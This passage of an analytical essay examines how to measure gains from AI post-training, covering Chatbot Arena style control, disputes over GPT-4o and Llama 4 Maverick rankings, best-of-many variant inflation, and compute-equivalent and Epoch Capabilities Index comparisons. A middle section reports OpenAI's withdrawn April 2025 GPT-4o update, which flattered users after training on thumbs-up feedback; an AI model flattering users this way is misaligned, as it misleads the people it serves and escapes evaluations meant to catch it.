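Most of the variation between the two rounds could be chance. But the coefficient for lists was well above LMSYS's 0.031 both times, and both 95% intervals exclude that figure. A correction estimated on one set of models and voters may therefore not suit another. For a small arena, it makes sense to check whether the gap between two releases changes with Arena's coefficients instead.

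In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million arena votes and found that votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. They explain that voters compare near-copies on the few details that differ. The effect was larger when the models' answers were more similar in wording and formatting.

If the factor applies to the log-odds, a newer version's 30-point lead is equivalent to about 41 points, so it should win about 56% of direct votes against the older version instead of 54%. Direct votes between an old and a new release are therefore worth examining separately when there are enough of them.

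### What the correction leaves in

Style control removes only the effects of features included in its regression. Flattery isn't one of them, so if it wins votes, it also raises the corrected score. Liu included a simple text-based flattery score among the 11 features and found no significant effect (p = 0.72). This is somewhat reassuring, but the score may miss subtler flattery, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had pleased users in small trials despite its flattery.

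Adjusting for length or formatting also doesn't correct for mistakes that voters find convincing. In Wu and Aji's experiment, one minor factual error lowered crowd workers' score for a 100-word answer by only 17 points. If a revision makes a model more fluent and slightly less accurate, voters may not notice the loss of accuracy.

People may also differ in the style they like, but the regression uses the same coefficients for everyone. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) calculated separate rankings for 115 active users of Chatbot Arena. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall ranking was only 0.04 using Bradley-Terry, but 0.43 using Elo ratings. Some of these users had cast only 25 votes, too few to rank up to 20 models reliably, so much of the disagreement is probably noise. The study does not show how much of the rest comes from differences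 in taste.

### Whether style should count

There is a good case for leaving style in the score. Headings and emphasis can help a reader find what matters, and a longer answer may save the user a second question. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, in which such cues helped people learn from instructional material and reduced the mental effort they reported. These results suggest that presentation can have practical value beyond winning votes, although the participants weren't choosing between chatbots.

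The uncorrected score may be more relevant to someone choosing an assistant, because they will read answers in the model's default style. That reason carries less weight for someone asking what post-training added to a model's abilities. If a one-line instruction makes the older version write answers as long and well organised as the newer version's, and voters then like both equally, the revision has improved the default style but may have added no new skill.

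Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing corrected and uncorrected rankings together. For two releases with the same base, the change in their score gap under style control is an estimate of how much the measured features contributed to the gap. This estimate could be too high or too low for style as a whole, because the correction can remove differences in substance and can miss flattery or tone.

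A randomised experiment would give a clearer answer. Researchers could take the two releases' answers to the same prompts, put half the pairs into a common layout without changing the content, and have people vote without knowing which pairs had been altered. Any drop in the newer release's lead among the altered pairs would measure how much its formatting had contributed. Length would be harder to test, because shortening an answer usually removes some of its content.

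## When arena and benchmark results disagree

Even with style control, arena scores and benchmark scores can move in opposite directions. In November 2024, a new version of GPT-4o ranked first in the arena but scored lower than its predecessor on science and mathematics tests. In April 2025, one version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second in the arena and another ranked 32nd.

### GPT-4o in 2024

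OpenAI released the third dated snapshot of GPT-4o on 20 November 2024. According to Neowin's *OpenAI releases updated GPT-4o model that reclaims the No.1 spot* (2024), the model had spent the previous week in the arena as "anonymous-chatbot", where it collected more than 8,000 votes and scored 1361. Its creative-writing score was 1402, up from 1365 for the previous version. It also ranked first for coding, for hard prompts, and overall with style control on.

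A day later, Artificial Analysis published much less favorable results, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's latest model may be a regression in performance* (2024). The table lists them alongside figures from Epoch AI's *GPT-4o (Nov 2024)* and Coagulopath's *The Fate of GPT-4o*, a personal blog post that collected scores for several versions, including one that ChatGPT used in September.

| Measure | May | August | September, ChatGPT | November |
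|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena score | 1285 | – | – | 1361 |
| Quality index (Artificial Analysis) | – | 77 | – | 71 |
| GPQA Diamond (Artificial Analysis) | – | 51% | – | 39% |
| MATH (Artificial Analysis) | – | 78% | – | 69% |
| GPQA Diamond (Epoch AI) | 49% | – | – | 48% |
| MATH, hardest level (Epoch AI) | 51% | – | – | 50% |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 54.0 | 56.0 | 54.3 | 52.8 |
| Aider (coding) | 72.9% | 71.4% | 72.2% | 71.4% |
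| Tokens per second (Artificial Analysis) | – | about 80 | – | about 180 |

The November version leads the May version by 76 points in the arena, so it should win about 61% of votes between the two. Coagulopath puts the share at 70%, which is too high for that gap.

OpenAI's own tests also show a decline. Coagulopath quotes results from *simple-evals*, OpenAI's published testing code, in which MMLU fell from 87.2% to 85.7% and GPQA from 53.1% to 46.0%. Coagulopath doesn't say which earlier snapshot each starting figure comes from.

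The fall on GPQA is therefore 12 points according to Artificial Analysis, 7 according to OpenAI and 1 according to Epoch AI. These figures may differ partly because they compare the November version with different earlier versions. August's version did best on LiveBench, so a comparison with August may show a larger fall than one with May. But Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI also report different scores for the November version, 39% in one test and 48% in the other on the same 198 questions, probably because their test conditions differed.

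Grading may be one reason the results disagree. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that Artificial Analysis began accepting multiple-choice answers worded "The best answer is A", which helped raise its overall score for Llama 4 Scout from 36 to 43. If GPT-4o started wording its final answers differently in November, a strict grader could have marked some correct answers wrong, though nobody has shown that this happened.

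Between May and November, the arena score rose a great deal, but none of the benchmark scores in the table improved. The size of the decline in benchmark scores is uncertain.

### Three explanations for the November version

OpenAI may have traded reasoning for writing in post-training. It advertised the update as more natural and engaging to read, and the creative-writing score went up. Meta found a similar tension when it post-trained Llama 4. *The Llama 4 herd* (Meta, 2025) describes balancing reasoning, conversation and different kinds of input as the company's biggest challenge. Meta found that supervised fine-tuning and preference training could limit what the model explored during reinforcement learning, and so make it less accurate in reasoning, coding and mathematics.

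There is little independent evidence that GPT-4o's writing improved. The November version placed first on EQ-Bench, a creative-writing test judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it was tied with a model of only nine billion parameters. Coagulopath read the samples and found most of them generic.

The November version may also have lost less reasoning ability than its scores suggest. If it just wrote out less of its working, as GPT-4's June 2023 version did, a different prompt could recover some of the lost points. Neither form of this explanation accounts for the doubling in speed.

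Artificial Analysis inferred from the speed and the lower scores that the November version was probably a smaller model. It noted that OpenAI's models often run fast on launch day, probably because the company sets aside extra capacity, but Artificial Analysis had never seen speed double. Because OpenAI had not cut the price, it advised developers to test carefully before switching from the August version.

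Speed alone is weak evidence of size. Coagulopath adds that the November version knows less about some obscure computer games than the original GPT-4 did. But that comparison skips the May and August versions, so it doesn't show that OpenAI changed the network in November. Asking all three snapshots the same few thousand factual questions would be a better test, since a much smaller network should recall fewer facts. Epoch AI's nearly equal scores are some evidence against a large reduction in size.

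If the network did shrink, the two releases do not share the same base model, and neither the rise in votes nor the fall in test scores measures the effect of post-training.

The remaining explanation is that voters rewarded style. Coagulopath reports that style control lowered the November version's score by about 50 points, and that it stayed first only because its closest rivals lost points too. Its staying first suggests that length and formatting don't fully explain the model's success. But its rank doesn't show how much they contributed to its lead over the May version, because rank also depends on the other models' scores. If the correction had left the May version's score unchanged, the lead would have shrunk from about 75 points to 25, which corresponds to winning 54% of the votes, but if the May version had also lost 50 points, the lead would have stayed the same.

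Arena visitors also ask different questions from those in benchmarks. Few ask about graduate-level science, while better prose can improve almost any answer, so a model could get worse at GPQA and still give most visitors answers they prefer. The model's gains in the arena's coding and mathematics rankings are consistent with this, because visitors' questions may be much easier than the benchmarks'.

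Post-training aimed at conversation, and voters' preference for the resulting style, probably account for most of the arena gain. There is some evidence that the network is also smaller, not enough to establish it but enough to keep it a serious possibility. The May and August snapshots are therefore a better comparison for measuring post-training in the GPT-4o series.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

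The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew from ChatGPT in April 2025 shows how training on users' reactions can go wrong. The update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong, but that users' feedback can favour agreeable answers. It believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

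ChatGPT's memory of a user's earlier conversations made the flattery worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that memory does so in general. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave a simpler explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Unlike the November version, this update did well both with users and on tests. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because users in the small-scale trial had responded well. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide whether to release the update measured flattery.

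The trial was also not fully independent of the training. In such trials OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, among other things, and it had just trained the update to get better feedback of this kind. A good result therefore partly confirmed that the training had worked, whether or not the answers had improved. Arena scores have the same problem if a developer trains on arena votes.

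Before withdrawing the update, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. It later promised to add tests for flattery and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good. The episode is a reason not to rely on votes and benchmarks just because they agree, since both can miss the same fault.

### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025 and advertised an arena score of 1417. In its announcement, Meta attributed that score to an "experimental chat version", which was not the model people could download. The experimental version ranked second. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it a few days later, according to The Decoder.

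LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests so that people could read its answers, which were consistently long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena complained in a statement, which Willison (2025) reproduces, that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the entry was a model customised for human preference. It also promised to update its rules.

Meta had some defence. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules didn't expressly forbid customised versions and that the entry's name included "Experimental". But there was no notice that the result didn't apply to the freely available model. Meta told The Verge, a technology news site, that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat.

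Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, attributed the uneven quality people had reported to services that were still adjusting their installations of the new models. He also denied that Meta had trained on test sets. Faulty installations may explain some early complaints, but they can't be the main reason for the arena gap if Meta entered a different model from the one it released.

A year later Fortune (2026) wrote that Meta had been caught manipulating published benchmark results. LMArena itself objected only to the lack of a clear description, and did not allege that anyone had altered votes or scores.

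The two versions of Maverick are useful for measuring post-training because they probably share a base, and Meta customised one of them for conversation. Outsiders can't confirm the shared base, since Meta released the weights of only the other version. If the base is the same, the gap of 30 places shows how much different post-training can change an arena ranking. The case is unusually favourable to post-training, because Meta tuned the conversational version for the kind of judgement that the arena records.

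With style control, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth, at 1307. This suggests that length and formatting explain only part of its advantage. Tone and emoji may explain more, since its rank fell when LMArena's researchers corrected for those too. The drop from 1417 to 1307 also reflects changes in the scale, so a proper estimate would need both versions' scores under the same correction.

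The downloadable version of Llama 4 Maverick did much better on benchmarks than in the arena. Artificial Analysis gave it 49 points on its index, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and four points behind DeepSeek-V3-0324. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the model 15th of the 101 that Epoch was tracking at the time. Its arena rank of 32nd is therefore poor evidence of weak reasoning. The Decoder notes that small margins separated many of the models, and the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

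Maverick's benchmark results also disagreed with each other. It had a good average on short questions, but on Fiction.live's test of how well models understand long stories, it scored 28.1% at 120,000 tokens, compared with 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Why the best of many variants scores too high

Developers can also raise an arena score by testing many variants privately and publishing the best one. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit of the arena by researchers at Cohere and several universities, identified 27 private Meta models there in the month before Llama 4's release, and another 16 in the arena for image tasks. Google had 10 private models between January and March 2025.

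A Gemini model reached the top of the arena leaderboard on 14 November 2024, GPT-4o replaced it on the 20th, and another Gemini model took over on the 21st. *The Leaderboard Illusion* argues that one company is unlikely to reach the top twice in a week unless it is testing several variants at once. This inference is reasonable but rests on circumstantial evidence.

Picking the highest score inflates it even if the variants are equally good. Suppose two variants both have a true rating of 1300, and that chance makes each one's measured rating either 1290 or 1310 with equal probability. The developer publishes the higher result. That is 1310 unless both come out low, which happens a quarter of the time, so the published rating averages

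¾ × 1310 + ¼ × 1290 = 1305

With five variants, all score low only once in 32 times, and the average rises to about 1309 even though the model is no better.

Real measurement errors vary more smoothly. Near an even split, one percentage point of the vote corresponds to about seven arena points, so a rating based on n votes has a standard error of about 347/√n points, ignoring ties. If errors follow a bell curve, the expected inflation is this standard error multiplied by a factor that grows slowly with the number of variants.

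| Equally good variants | Factor | Inflation after 1,200 votes each | Inflation after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 12 points | 7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 points | 14 points |

Cohere entered two identical copies of its Aya-Vision-8B model in the arena. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Cohere also entered two different variants of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097.

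LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlap, so the difference between their scores is ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who can publish the higher of two scores benefits from that noise.

### How large the effect is

The two sides give very different estimates of how much testing several variants raises the best score. In a simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, testing 20 variants raises it by about 50 points, although a summary elsewhere in the paper still gives about 100 points for 10 variants. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points in the table.

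*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical criticism of the simulation, addresses a version in which 20 variants gained 100 points. It argues that the simulation drew scores from bell curves without fitting the arena's Bradley-Terry model, and that the assumed spread of those curves determined the result. The published paper now describes simulated votes and a Bradley-Terry fit, but the spread still matters. For the best of 20 variants to score 50 points ahead, their measured scores need a standard deviation of about 27 points. Chance alone would produce that much variation only if each variant had around 170 votes.

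*The Leaderboard Illusion* and its critics at LMArena disagree mostly because they simulated different cases. The critics used identical submissions, so any gain was noise. *The Leaderboard Illusion* assumed that a developer's variants differ in their true ratings, as variants with different post-training usually do.

Suppose 27 variants have true ratings with a standard deviation of 20 points, and measurement adds an error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or about 22 points, and the highest-scoring variant should score about 45 points above the average. True differences account for 400/500 of the variance in scores, so on average the same share of that lead is real. The chosen variant is therefore about 36 points better than average with arena voters, and the other 9 points are measurement error.

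LMArena is right that new votes remove the lucky part. If the leaderboard pools votes from before and after the release, 11 points of inflation from 3,000 early votes should shrink to about 3 after another 9,000. More votes don't remove the real part, but LMArena considers it a benefit because the arena has helped the developer find its best model.

Releasing the variant that arena voters like best benefits people who want what those voters want, but that variant may not be the best at other work. A developer that selects on votes is in effect adding another step to its post-training. If a company chose an older release from three candidates and a newer one from 27, part of the newer model's arena lead would come from the wider choice, even if the training recipe had not improved. A benchmark that played no role in the selection might show a much smaller gain.

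*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports an experiment on how far a model can adapt to the arena. The researchers kept the amount of fine-tuning data fixed and raised the share of arena data from zero to 70%. The win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that Arena-Hard has only 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how many human votes a model would gain. The objection is sound, but there could still be a smaller effect on human votes.

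Private testing also gives developers more of this data. When Cohere entered three variants instead of one, the share of arena prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

Neither side is neutral, since several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes in the arena, and LMArena was defending its own product. The audit found no private models from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew they could test several private models at once. LMArena says that it had published its policy in March 2024, that the policy was open to any developer, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025.

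### Changes to the arena's rules

Under the earlier rules in LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, a developer could enter an unreleased model anonymously and receive its rating privately. LMArena then removed the model. After criticism, LMArena planned to label a score "provisional" if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The label would stay until the released model had collected 2,000 new votes.

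The rules also became stricter about which model a score describes. Arena's policy of 30 April 2026 requires a developer to confirm in writing that the model it tests before release is identical to the one it will release. The public must be able to use the model within two weeks of the score's publication. If the released model differs, Arena removes the entry until it can retest the model. Another version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, adds that the developer must give Arena access for at least 30 days.

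These rules address what happened with Maverick, but a developer can comply with them and still choose its release from dozens of private variants. Comparing two releases with the same base using only votes cast after both became public would remove the part of the chosen variant's score that came from luck. To judge the rest of the score, readers would need to know how many variants the developer tried and how it chose between them.

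## Comparing the gain with that from a new base model

A gain of 15.6 points on SWE-bench Verified can't be compared directly with a gain of 76 arena points, and neither figure shows whether a revision improved a model as much as a new base would have. METR used the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 as its yardstick, but that works only for METR's own set of tasks. Two more widely applicable units are training compute, the number of calculations (FLOP) used to train a model, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score.

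### Gains measured in training compute

The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, calculate it in four steps:

1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C.
2. Measure the score p* of the same model with the improvement added.
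3. Estimate the compute C′ that would bring a model without the improvement up to p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

One of their cases concerns a verifier, a model that picks the best of many candidate solutions to a mathematics problem. Its developers first trained it on whether each final answer was right, then on people's judgements of every step. The change raised the score by about 8 points. In the same experiment, a model with about 200 times as much pretraining compute scored 20 points higher without the change, at 72% instead of 52%. If the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, the gain from the new feedback is

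200^(8/20) ≈ 8

so the developers would otherwise have needed about eight times the compute.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* plots capability against training compute and shows an innovation moving the whole line to the left, so a developer can reach the old level with less compute or a higher level with the same compute. Davidson and colleagues warn that these two ways of reading the gain give different factors if an improvement helps large models more than small ones, as step-by-step prompting usually does.

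The factor also depends on the test. Toolformer is a small model that researchers trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. Its gain was a factor of more than 20 on factual knowledge and arithmetic and more than 7 on question answering. It showed no significant gain on translation, even though it had a translation tool.

### What the 2023 survey found

Davidson and colleagues reviewed improvements that developers can make to a model after pretraining. Most helped more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some helped more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much compute as the original training.

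| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Training cost, share of original | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting | over 9 on several tests | none | up to 10 times |
| LATS, an agent scaffold | over 10 on HumanEval | none | about 80 times |
| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | over 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Toolformer | 1 to over 20 | 0.1% | unchanged |
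| Training on coding puzzles the model wrote itself | over 22 on coding | 0.04% | unchanged |
| Orca, trained on larger models' explanations | about 10 | 2.5% | unchanged |
| Minerva, trained further on scientific papers | about 5 on science, over 67 on mathematics | 10% | unchanged |
| InstructGPT, trained on human preferences | none to over 3,900 | 0.31% | unchanged |

The survey covers tools, prompts and scaffolds as well as training. Prompts and scaffolds are test conditions, so the first two rows don't show what a revision contributes. Minerva's extra training on 118 gigabytes of papers is closer to mid-training. The survey's headline result therefore estimates how much a finished model can improve by any cheap means, which is broader than the effect of new post-training.

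The factor can vary widely for a single model, as it does for InstructGPT. The figure of 3,900 is based on the preferences of human raters, which its developers had trained it to satisfy, and Davidson and colleagues call it overly optimistic. The same training brought no gain on many conventional language tests.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and several features of the published results inflate the factors. Researchers tend to report the tests on which their method looks best. Google trained its largest PaLM model on too little data for its size, so the extra compute helped less than it could have, which made improvements to the smaller models look more valuable. When larger models hardly do better on a test, almost any improvement appears equivalent to an enormous amount of compute. A straight-line estimate gives Minerva a factor of 1,700 on MATH, which Davidson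 and colleagues find implausible.

Multiplying the factors together would also be wrong, because improvements aimed at the same task probably overlap. The compute figures leave out labour. The step-by-step feedback for the verifier took only about 0.001% of the pretraining compute, but people had to label 800,000 steps, which is over a thousand hours' work even at five seconds each. The individual factors are rough, but it seems safe to conclude that changes after pretraining that took little compute could match a severalfold increase in compute on the tasks they targeted.

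### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the ECI. It treats a model's score on a benchmark as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise as capability grows. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The curve has the same shape as the one behind arena ratings, with the benchmark in place of the rival model. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores together. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, provided that other models link their tests.

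Epoch AI scales its index so that the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful. When Epoch AI launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

The index can also be converted into training compute. Within three families of Llama models, each trained by one recipe at several sizes, Ho and colleagues found that capability rises by k times the natural logarithm of compute. The average value of k was 0.168. On their original scale the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and the October version 1.97, so the compute-equivalent gain from the revision was

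e^((1.97 − 1.81)/0.168) ≈ 2.6

The factor would be 3.8 with the lowest of the three values of k, 0.12, and 2.2 with the highest, 0.20. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Dario Amodei as saying that leading companies often find small multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes medium ones of about 2, and occasionally very large ones of about 10. The October Sonnet's gain would be a little above medium on this scale, though it probably combined several such discoveries.

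GPT-5 scored 2.65 on the original scale, so 20 ECI points correspond to 0.84 units. A tenfold increase in training compute then adds about 9 points, or between 7 and 11 over the range of k.

### Revisions and new bases on one scale

The scores below come from one edition of Epoch AI's index, which covers models up to June 2026. The last column uses the rate of 9.2 points per tenfold increase in compute, and the changes are calculated from unrounded scores.

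| Pair | Time between releases | Before | After | Change | Equivalent compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March and June 2023 | 3 months | 125.8 | 121.7 | −4.1 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4o, May and August 2024 | 3 months | 128.8 | 129.1 | +0.4 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o, May and November 2024 | 6 months | 128.8 | 129.3 | +0.5 | 1.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June and October 2024 | 4 months | 130.0 | 134.3 | +4.3 | 3.0 |
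| DeepSeek-V3 and its March 2025 revision | 3 months | 133.0 | 137.1 | +4.0 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, January and May 2025 | 4 months | 139.7 | 142.0 | +2.3 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-4.5 | 23 months | 125.8 | 137.6 | +11.8 | 19 |

GPT-4.5 had a much larger base model than GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 18 times as much as GPT-4. The index implies a factor of 19, but the two figures are this close partly by luck, because OpenAI had also improved its methods in those two years. As a rough guide, the best of these revisions gained about a third as much as an 18-fold increase in training compute did.

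The October Sonnet's gain also kept pace with improvement in the best available models. Ho and colleagues found that the best available model improved by 0.55 of their units a year, or about 13 ECI points. At that rate, four months would add 4.4 points, almost exactly the gain from Anthropic's single revision.

Time horizons give a similar result. According to Epoch AI, METR's time horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The October Sonnet's horizon was 1.8 times its predecessor's, which in doublings is a little under a fifth of the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Its gain of 4.3 ECI points is also a little under a fifth of the 24 points between those two models. However, the step to GPT-5 included a great deal of new post-training, so it measures a whole generation of progress and not just the value of a new base model.

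The GPT-4 row should carry little weight. The index compares the two versions partly through different tests, because Epoch AI lacked some benchmark results for the March release. Epoch AI also takes many scores on older benchmarks from developers' reports, which may have favoured the March release. The interval around the March release's score runs from 121.4 to 133.4, so the apparent fall of four points could be close to zero.

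The other intervals are also wide, and those for the two Sonnets, 127.3 to 137.5 and 130.9 to 141.0, overlap a good deal. The difference between two models' scores is probably more certain than either score, because an error in a benchmark's estimated difficulty affects both, but Epoch AI doesn't give an interval for the difference.

Scores from different editions shouldn't be mixed, because Epoch AI refits the whole index when it adds results. A later edition puts the October Sonnet at 133, one point lower than before, and the May and November versions of GPT-4o at 128 and 129. Sonnet's shift between editions is at least as large as the difference between the two GPT-4o versions.

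A single index can also hide a specialised improvement. Claude models do better on SWE-bench Verified than their general capability predicts, and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on code. A revision aimed only at coding would gain less on the ECI than on coding tests, so its compute-equivalent gain would understate how much it had improved at coding.

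### What the GPT-5 series would show

The same edition gives these scores for the GPT-5 series.

| Release | Date | ECI | Change from previous release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.8 | −0.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.8 | +3.9 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 155.9 | +2.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 156.2 | +0.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.6 | +2.4 |

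If the disputed press account is right that GPT-5.5 was the first of these models with a newly pretrained base, revisions of the previous base brought 6.2 points in seven months, and the first release on the new base brought 2.4 more. OpenAI would then have sustained about four-fifths of the usual pace of frontier progress without a new pretraining run. Post-training would not account for all of the earlier gain, because GPT-5.2's later knowledge cutoff means OpenAI must at least have done more mid-training.

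If GPT-5.2 already had a new base, the totals would nearly reverse, with the two releases that introduced a base accounting for 6.3 of the 8.6 points and the other three for 2.3. The ECI can't show which account is right, so the series doesn't prove that post-training now produces most of the gain. The best estimate of a revision's effect here is the step from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.3-Codex, which was about two points in two months.

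Some of the rise in ECI may also come from letting the newer models reason for longer. Epoch AI gives each model one ECI, however many levels of reasoning effort it tested. The results for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 include an "extra high" setting, while those for GPT-5 go up to "high".

The new base may be worth more than the 2.4 points that could be inferred from the press account. GPT-5.5 came out just seven weeks after GPT-5.4, so the gain was fast. More importantly, the old base had been through several rounds of post-training, while GPT-5.5 was the first release on the new one. If its post-training was less developed, the difference understates what the new base will be worth once OpenAI has revised it a few times.

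There are practical reasons to expect this. Epoch AI explains that post-training a larger model takes more time and compute, because the model attempts many practice tasks during reinforcement learning and each attempt uses more compute. Developers also need to experiment with the new model and collect suitable data. Epoch AI thinks this is why OpenAI built GPT-5 on a smaller model instead of applying its newest methods to GPT-4.5.

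GPT-4.5, which scored 137.6, may be the best example of an undervalued base. Two months later, OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which it made by mid-training and post-training an older base, and which scored 137.5. Someone who judged the two pretraining runs by these releases would think the larger one had added nothing.

### What changed with reasoning models

Before September 2024, most developers spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training, so a revision could use only a small fraction of a model's training compute. According to Epoch AI, reasoning methods made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. Tripling a stage that uses 1% of training compute raises the total by only 2%, so developers had a strong incentive to expand post-training first.

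Epoch AI also estimates that these methods allow about ten times less pretraining for the same performance. It gives the example of a model that once needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, and would now need only $20 million and $2 million. It calls the tenfold figure a rough estimate, based on limited data, that varies with the benchmark. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 fit this estimate reasonably well. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, about a sixth as much as GPT-4.5. GPT-5 still scored 12 points higher on the ECI.

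Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o would have needed on the order of ten times as much pretraining to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on GPQA, MATH and mock AIME problems. This factor includes the effect of o1's longer reasoning when it answers. According to one commentator's reading of the analysis, about half of the benefit comes from the training itself and remains when a model answers without long reasoning.

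DeepSeek's models are a better-documented case, because R1 started from V3's base. R1 scored 6.7 points more than the original V3, a gain equivalent to using about five times the training compute. Epoch AI estimates that V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and R1 took 3.5 × 10²⁴, about 6% more. The conversion rate suggests that using that extra 6% for more of the same pretraining would have added about 0.2 points. However, R1 writes out much longer working than V3 before it answers, so part of the 6.7-point gain comes from the extra compute used for each answer.

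Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, five months after Grok 3, may be an example on a far larger scale. Epoch AI estimates training compute at 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 3 and 5.0 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, though it marks the Grok 4 figure as speculative. It doesn't say whether the two models share a base. If they do, and xAI spent the difference on post-training, that difference is about 43% of Grok 3's total training compute and about seven times what OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

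The ECI rose from 139.1 for Grok 3 to 147.1 for Grok 4. An 8-point gain is equivalent to about 7.5 times the training compute, but xAI's total rose by a factor of only about 1.4. The gain is almost twice the October Sonnet's, but it was expensive. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost about $500 million, so even a 30% share for post-training would be about $150 million. The survey's finding that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% of the original training wouldn't apply to such a model.

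Results from 2023 and 2024 are therefore weak evidence of how much a revision can achieve now, because METR's experiments with GPT-4, the GPT-4o snapshots and most of the methods in the survey used far less reinforcement learning. The gain also depends on the kind of task. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance, followed by progress two to three times as fast as that of other models. This pattern appears on the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests, all of which lean towards mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest. The paper finds no acceleration on WeirdML, where a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, although the data from before reasoning models cover only about a year.

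The recent gains also don't show how much the next tenfold increase in post-training will bring. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could expand reasoning training tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining after two such increases, or eight months. Another tenfold increase would then raise total compute more than fivefold, which would remove the main reason for preferring more post-training to a new base model. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected that developers could sustain this growth for little more than a year.

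Letting a model reason longer when it answers also raises these scores. Epoch AI notes that longer reasoning spread at the same time as heavier reinforcement learning, so Epoch AI's trends can't separate the two effects. Comparing a revision with a new base model therefore requires matched token limits, as does comparing DeepSeek-V3 with its revision. If a gain appears only when the newer model is allowed to write more, it comes partly from extra computation that must be repeated for every answer.
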